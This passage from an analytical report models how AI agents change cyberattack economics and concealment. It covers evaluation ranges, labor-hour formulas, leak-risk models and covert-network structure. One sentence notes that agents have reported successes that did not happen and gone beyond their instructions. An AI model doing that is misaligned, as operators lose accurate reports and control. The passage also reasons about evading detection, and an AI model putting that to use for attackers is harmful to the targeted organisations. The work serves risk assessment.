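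In one case, an agent used progress that a different model had left on the target system. This head start makes the agents' low cost slightly less impressive. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents could do the same in real networks that companies haven't fully cleaned up, and that this would make attribution harder. An agent that finds the same way in and sets off an alarm could also expose a first attacker who has stayed hidden for months.

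RAND's target systems were passive, so neither experiment can show whether a novice with an agent would get caught. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests will probably need defenders who can detect and respond to an attack. They add that such tests are much more expensive and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

### What it would take to test months of concealment

These tests cover hours of work, while the SVR spied through SolarWinds's software for about seven months. Making the tests longer without adding defenders wouldn't help much, because an agent can stay in a network indefinitely if nobody is looking for it.

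| Test | Time involved | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | About 20 hours for human experts | None active, and no penalty for alarms |
| Zero Energy | Median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra | Automated protection software, but no security team |
| RAND's challenges | Up to 8 hours for participants, less than 1 hour per challenge for agents | Passive systems |
| CyScenarioBench | No published figure | Monitoring tools that respond to the attacker |

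A direct test would be possible but expensive. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent can stay hidden for seven months at least 90 percent of the time, testers would need 29 runs in which nobody discovered it, or 46 runs if defenders discovered it once. With one full-time defender for each network, 29 runs would take 203 months of human work, or about 34,000 hours. Even if all the runs took place at the same time, the test would take seven months, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra both came out in 2026, and one failed every attempt at Zero Energy while the other never failed.

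Testers could use AI defenders to save labor, but they would then learn only how well the agent hides from those defenders. They could also speed up the simulation by skipping the days on which nothing happens. This would work for some purposes, such as checking whether an agent's tools survive a software update, but less well for testing patience, because the agent would never have to wait.

Another problem is that the tests' goals don't reward restraint. On Zero Energy, the models had no reason to stop before they controlled the research department's systems. On a typical range, an agent that gave up access, as the SolarWinds attackers did, would fail. To measure this restraint, testers would have to give a model credit for access it chose not to use and deduct points when it stole more than it needed.

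## Whether labor-hour equivalents overstate what AI adds

Suppose a hacker's AI agents do work that would have taken skilled people 4,500 hours. Counting labor hours equates the hacker with a gang that worked those hours. The count overstates what AI adds if the gang would achieve more than the hacker, and understates it if the gang would achieve less. There are good arguments for both, and a few simple formulas show how much each argument could matter. Nobody has measured most of the inputs, so many of the numbers in the formulas are invented.

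### Why the extra hours may be worth less

Hours of one kind of work can't always replace hours of another. Suppose a theft takes 3,000 hours of hacking, 1,500 hours of research on the target and 500 hours from someone who can get into the building. A gang has exactly enough of each. If AI supplies another 27,000 hours of hacking, the total rises from 5,000 hours to 32,000, but the gang can still carry out only one theft. AI could probably do much of the research too, but the gang would still be limited by the hours of the person who can get into the building.

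Human decisions also limit speed. Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra agents can speed up an operation, applies to work that people keep for themselves. If people do a share h of the work and AI does the rest s times as fast as they would, the whole operation becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Anthropic put the human share of GTG-1002's effort at 10 to 20 percent. If people still had to do that share, even infinitely fast agents would make an operation only five to ten times as fast. An operation at RAND's OC4 level, which takes 200,000 hours, would still need 20,000 to 40,000 hours of human work, or 10 to 20 people for a year. If operators delegated more, so that approvals took only 3 percent of the time, as in one of Anthropic's examples, the limit would rise to about 33 times as fast.

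Larger teams spend more time keeping each other informed. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950. If every pair talks for 15 minutes a week, each member spends a little over two hours a week on these talks in a team of ten, and almost 25 hours in a team of 100. Managers avoid this by dividing people into groups. If 100 people work in ten groups of ten, and only the group leaders talk across groups, 495 pairs need to talk.

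Agents that have to agree on a plan face the same problem, so 100 agents may do much less than 100 times the work of one. But the formula also applies to the human team. If 100 people each spend 25 hours of a 40-hour week talking, they have about 1,500 hours left for everything else. An AI system that did 1,500 hours' worth of work a week could replace all of them, even though they are paid for 4,000 hours.

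A single action can also be enough to break secrecy. If each action carries an independent risk r of exposure, the chance of completing k actions without exposure is (1 − r)^k. The table assumes that r is 0.2 percent and that exposure ends the operation.

| Actions planned | Chance of completing them all unexposed | Average number completed before exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 48 |
| 500 | 37% | 316 |
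| 5,000 | Less than 0.01% | 499 |

Going from 500 planned actions to 5,000 takes ten times the labor but raises the average number completed by only 58 percent. However much labor the attacker has, that average cannot exceed (1 − r)/r, where r is the risk per action. The limit is 499 here, and halving r would double it.

### Why the count may be too low

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that a shortage of skilled attackers has limited the number of attacks, since plenty of companies are vulnerable. Most stages of an attack required people, but many people with the right skills preferred legal software jobs, and the threat of arrest discouraged others. If this is right, AI supplies the skilled labor that attackers were short of.

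An agent also saves a gang the work of hiring, training and managing people, which a labor-hour count leaves out. Conti, for example, was always recruiting and had disputes over pay. If a new programmer works for a year but spends the first three months learning the job, the gang pays for 2,000 hours and gets 1,500 hours of useful work. An agent therefore has to do only 1,500 hours' worth of work to replace the programmer.

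Speed can matter more than the number of labor-hours. When a software maker fixes a flaw, attackers can still exploit it at companies that haven't installed the update. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Suppose that every two weeks, half of the companies still vulnerable install the update, and that preparing an attack takes 1,000 hours of work. Ten people would need two and a half weeks, by which time 42 percent of the companies would still be vulnerable. Agents that did the same work in a day would find 95 percent still vulnerable, giving them more than twice as many targets for the same labor-hours.

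A fast attack also gives defenders less time to notice it. If they have a 5 percent chance of noticing it on any given day, an attack lasting two and a half weeks has a 59 percent chance of being noticed, and a one-day attack has a 5 percent chance. This benefit disappears if the risk comes from each action rather than each day, because the agents take just as many actions in less time. Much of the disagreement about speed and secrecy is about which kind of risk is larger.

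Some victims are so poorly defended that attackers hardly need to hide. Murphy and Stone describe how the credit bureau Equifax received a warning about a serious flaw in March 2017 but missed one old application when it installed the update. Chinese state hackers got in that May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and stole records on about 148 million Americans.

Finally, Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. An attacker with more agents may choose to attack more companies instead. If the operator's decisions don't increase with the number of victims, Gustafson's law gives a better estimate. It says that n agents do

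h + (1 − h)n

times as much work as one in the same time, where h is the share of the time that goes to human work. With 100 agents and a human share of 10 percent, the attacker can do about 90 times as much work. For a job of fixed size, Amdahl's law gives a gain of only nine. The PaperCut campaign was closer to Gustafson's case, and an operation against a single ministry is closer to Amdahl's.

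### A team of ten and a lone operator

Replacing people with software also removes people who could talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of this risk to show that secrets such as a faked moon landing would not last. The chance L that an insider has exposed a secret after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

where N is the number of people who know and p is each person's chance of giving it away in a year, by accident or on purpose.

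Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the NSA's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee syphilis study and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates range from about 4 in a million to 245 in a million. He counted far more people than probably knew the secrets, which makes people look better at keeping secrets than they are. But he also used only secrets that came out, which makes people look worse at it.

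At Grimes's highest estimate, a team of ten has a 0.24 percent chance of exposure in a year and a lone operator has a 0.02 percent chance. The team's risk is ten times as high, but both risks are tiny. Grimes concludes that secrets last mainly because few people know them.

Criminals are probably worse at keeping secrets than government employees. Grimes's method, applied to the 20 months of leaked Conti chats and a headcount of 100, gives each person about a 0.5 percent chance of exposing the secret in a year, more than 20 times his highest estimate. At that rate, a team of ten has a 4.8 percent chance of exposure in a year, compared with 0.5 percent for a lone operator. This estimate is rough. If each of the 463 aliases in the chats belonged to a different person who knew the secret, the chance per person would be closer to 0.1 percent. Most accounts also credit the leak to an outside researcher,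 while Grimes's model covers only insiders.

The model also assumes that the risk of a leak is the same every day. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, calls the process "memoryless". But Conti's chats leaked two days after the gang declared its support for Russia, so a leader's decision can suddenly make a leak much more likely.

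The original formula had an error that matters for a gang that replaces its staff. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, explains that it works only when the number of people stays constant. Otherwise, the risk has to be added up over time:

L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt), where φ(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^N(t)

Suppose a gang has 80 members for a year, then replaces 70 of them with AI and runs for another year. With p at 0.5 percent, the original formula gives a 9 percent chance of exposure over the two years, because it treats the gang as having had ten members throughout. The corrected formula gives 32 percent. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), the article's handling editor and a critic disagreed about whether the error mattered. It made little difference to Grimes's conclusions, which assume constant numbers, but correcting it more than triples the probability in this example.

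Even 32 percent is too low if the former members still remember what they learned. Counting all 80 people for both years gives 48 percent, and people who have just lost their jobs may be more likely to talk. A new gang that never hires these people gets the full secrecy benefit, while an established gang that dismisses them gets much less.

### Adding the AI to the risk of exposure

An agent can't defect, but its records or its provider can expose the operation. To include this, we can add two yearly rates to the exponent in Grimes's formula, a for the agent's records and b for the provider:

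L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N + a + b))

The table sets a at 0.02 and b at 0.3, both invented, and gives the chance of exposure within a year.

| Who carries out the operation | At Grimes's highest leak rate | At the leak rate estimated from Conti |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people without AI | 0.24% | 4.8% |
| One person, ignoring any risk from AI | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| One person whose agents run on private hardware | 2.0% | 2.5% |
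| One person whose agents use a commercial model | 27% | 28% |

At Conti's leak rate, replacing nine of ten people with AI lowers the total risk only if the AI adds a yearly rate of less than about 0.04. At Grimes's highest rate, the limit is about 0.002. An AI run by a commercial provider could easily exceed either limit. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 within two weeks of its first confirmed attack, although GTG-20006 may have gone unnoticed for months. An attacker who runs a model privately and deletes its records is much more likely to stay below the limit.

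The formula counts each of these as one exposure, but they aren't equally harmful. A provider may ban an account without learning who was behind it, and the attacker can then open another. A former colleague may know the attacker's name and address.

Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, because agents can work around the clock and write new exploits, and they don't know who is operating them. But attackers will be harder to identify only if operators keep their own habits out of the operation. GTG-1002's operators still worked office hours, and the attacker in Addis Ababa gave his agent a résumé.

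### The trade-off between secrecy and efficiency

Carlo Morselli and colleagues gave the best-known account of this trade-off between efficiency and security in 2007. Sharing information lets a group work quickly, but police might discover each contact between members. Keeping members apart protects them but slows the work. Morselli and colleagues argued that the better choice depends partly on how soon the group has to act. Drug traffickers need regular income, so they lean toward efficiency, while terrorists can wait longer and lean toward security.

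Manzi and Calderoni, in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, doubt that criminals and terrorists differ so sharply. They simulated drug-trafficking groups over five years, using data from a large police investigation in Naples. Efficient groups did better when police arrested few members, and secretive groups were more likely to survive when police arrested many. If this also holds for hackers, the careless attackers of 2026 may have been sensible to put speed first, as long as police rarely caught anyone like them. But a trafficking group can replace members after an arrest, while a lone hacker's operation usually ends when the hacker is arrested, however many AI agents remain.

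*The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2009) uses game theory to find the network that best balances secrecy and efficiency. In the 2008 version, if every member is equally likely to be exposed, the best network is either a star, in which everyone communicates through one person, or one in which everyone communicates with everyone else. Which is better depends on how easily outsiders can detect a contact. If exposure depends on a member's position in the network, the best structure is closer to a set of separate cells.

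A ten-person network has nine links if it is a star, with everyone linked only to one central person, and 45 if everyone is linked to everyone else. If each link has a 1 percent chance of detection, the star has a 91 percent chance of keeping all its links hidden, and the fully connected network has a 64 percent chance. BOSSAI's operator built a star, but probably because the agents couldn't communicate with each other, not for secrecy.

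Agents change how risky these links are. If they all run on one private computer, their messages never cross a network that police could watch, so they can share everything at little extra risk. If they use a commercial model, rearranging the agents won't hide their messages from the provider. Separate cells help only if each has its own machine, records and accounts, because otherwise one seized server exposes all of them.

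Researchers see a similar problem with informants in human networks. Crossley notes in *Strengths and vulnerabilities* that one informant in a dense network gives the police access to much of it, and cites research suggesting that the British suffragettes' network became sparser as they became more militant. An agent with a shared memory is in a denser network than the suffragettes were, because its files may describe the whole operation.

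Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008), in *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks*, add that the danger of sharing information depends on how much the authorities can get out of a prisoner. A prisoner can refuse to answer questions, but police who seize a server, for which they may need a warrant, can read any unencrypted logs on it. If the logs are encrypted, police may learn nothing from them, whereas few prisoners can guarantee that they will reveal nothing.

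Shapiro's *The terrorist's dilemma* examines why secret groups keep records and stay in contact even though both are dangerous. Leaders have to control members whose interests differ from theirs, such as those who waste money or use more violence than the leaders want. Monitoring them requires reports and messages that governments can find. Conti's leaders had the same problem with their chat servers.

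Shapiro's argument applies only partly to AI agents. An agent has no use for a share of the ransom, so the leader doesn't need accounts to catch it stealing or a way to punish it. But agents have reported successes that didn't happen and gone beyond their instructions, so an operator still has to check their work, which usually means keeping a record of it.

### How the 2025 risk model splits the effect of AI

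The formulas for team size and secrecy don't say how much harm AI adds overall. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates that for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a top intelligence service. For each, it calculates expected yearly harm as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage, such as getting into the network or moving through it. Experts estimate how each factor would change if AI could solve increasingly hard tasks from two hacking benchmarks.

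This breakdown is better than a labor-hour count because it separates effects that a single total would combine. Suppose AI raises the number of attackers by 50 percent and attempts per attacker by 20 percent, doubles the chance of success, and raises harm per success by 25 percent. Expected harm then rises 4.5-fold. The model divides this rise among the factors in proportion to the logarithms of their multipliers, so attackers account for 27 percent, attempts for 12 percent, success for 46 percent and harm per success for 15 percent.

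Extra labor should most directly increase the number of attempts, but that number was not the largest source of change in any of the nine cases. The reasons given included the risk of police detection and a lack of infrastructure, both of which a labor-hour count leaves out. The model's results also showed little sign that AI would help ransomware gangs move from attacking small companies to attacking large ones. The total number of attacks grew most for phishing by amateurs and data theft by very small groups.

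These results support the view that labor-hours overstate what AI adds, but the evidence is weak. Human experts, nine in total, estimated only one of the nine cases, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. In the ransomware case, where the two could be compared, the simulated experts' estimates of success were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attempts were often lower, by up to 70 percent. The number of attempts might therefore have mattered more if people had estimated all nine cases.

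In the model, the AI of late 2025 even reduced the expected harm from top-level espionage. The simulated experts predicted that the tools might mislead skilled spies and slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the average for a purely statistical reason. That AI solved about half of one benchmark and an eighth of the other, far below what models can do now, so the result is weak evidence about espionage in 2026.

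The model has no separate factor for coordination. The researchers say that help with planning could increase both the number of capable attackers and the number of attempts, but they leave this for later work. Their estimates may include some of this effect, because some of the benchmark tasks take several steps. The model also fixes each attacker's level in advance, so it doesn't estimate how many people a gang could do without.

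The model accounts for secrecy in several factors. To avoid counting the risk of getting caught twice, it sometimes leaves out the stage in which attackers evade defenses, or gives it a 100 percent chance of success, because the other stages already include that risk. But each stage can only succeed or fail, so an attacker who gets in but leaves behind a real name counts as a complete success, a problem the researchers acknowledge. They also assume that attackers have full use of the AI, which leaves out refusals and possible account bans by the provider.

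One way to account for exposure is to reduce the number of attempts. If attackers face a yearly exposure rate q and stop when exposed, they are active for an average of (1 − e^(−q))/q of the year. For spies who must stay hidden all year, the chance of success is multiplied by e^(−q), the probability that nothing exposes them in that time.

| Yearly exposure rate | Reduction in a criminal's attempts | Reduction in a spy's chance of success |
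|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 26% |
| 2 | 57% | 86% |

The same exposure rate therefore does much more damage to a spy than to a criminal who attacks one company after another. A model that included exposure would probably shift some of the estimated risk from espionage to crime.

### One operation estimated both ways

In the opening example, an attacker wants to steal data from 20 companies, at 250 hours of skilled work each, or 5,000 hours in total. A ten-person gang would need 12.5 weeks if its members spent no time coordinating. If each pair of members talks for 15 minutes a week, the gang gets through only 19 companies in that time. A lone operator with agents, who personally spends 10 percent of the 5,000 hours on the work, gets through all 20 in the same 12.5 weeks, but the two are equal when measured in labor hours.

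First, suppose the attackers are spies, and the data is worth having only if nobody discovers the operation during the 12.5 weeks. Each company has a 1 percent chance of exposing everything, and each person has a 0.5 percent chance per year of leaking. The operator also risks exposure through the agents' records or the AI provider.

Now suppose the attackers are extortionists, who keep what they have stolen even if someone discovers them. They get in through a software flaw. Every two weeks, half of the companies that still have the flaw fix it, so a slow attacker finds fewer companies still vulnerable. For simplicity, we assume that discovery doesn't interrupt the attacks, and that there are enough agents that only the operator's time limits how fast the attacks proceed.

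The table gives the average number of companies from which each attacker gets useful data.

| Goal and assumption about the operator | Gang | Operator with agents | The labor-hour count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying, 30% chance of exposure through AI | 15.5 | 11.4 | Overstates AI |
| Spying, 2% chance of exposure through AI | 15.5 | 16.0 | Is about right |
| Spying, 2% chance through AI, but agents triple the risk at each company | 15.5 | 10.6 | Overstates AI |
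| Extortion, operator does 20% of the work | 4.3 | 2.3 | Overstates AI |
| Extortion, operator does 10% | 4.3 | 4.6 | Is about right |
| Extortion, operator does 3% | 4.3 | 11.2 | Understates AI |

In the spy's case, the operator does slightly better than the gang only when the chance of exposure through AI is below about 5 percent. The gang loses time to communication and has more people who might talk. Noisy agents cancel the operator's advantage, and even perfect secrecy about the AI would raise the operator's average only to 16.3 companies.

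The extortionist's result depends mostly on the operator's own share of the work. At 20 percent, the top of Anthropic's range for GTG-1002, the operator needs 25 weeks, and most companies have fixed the flaw by then. At 3 percent, the operator finishes in less than four weeks and does more than twice as well as the gang. Doubling the number of agents would change none of the six results, because labor does not limit the operator in any of them.
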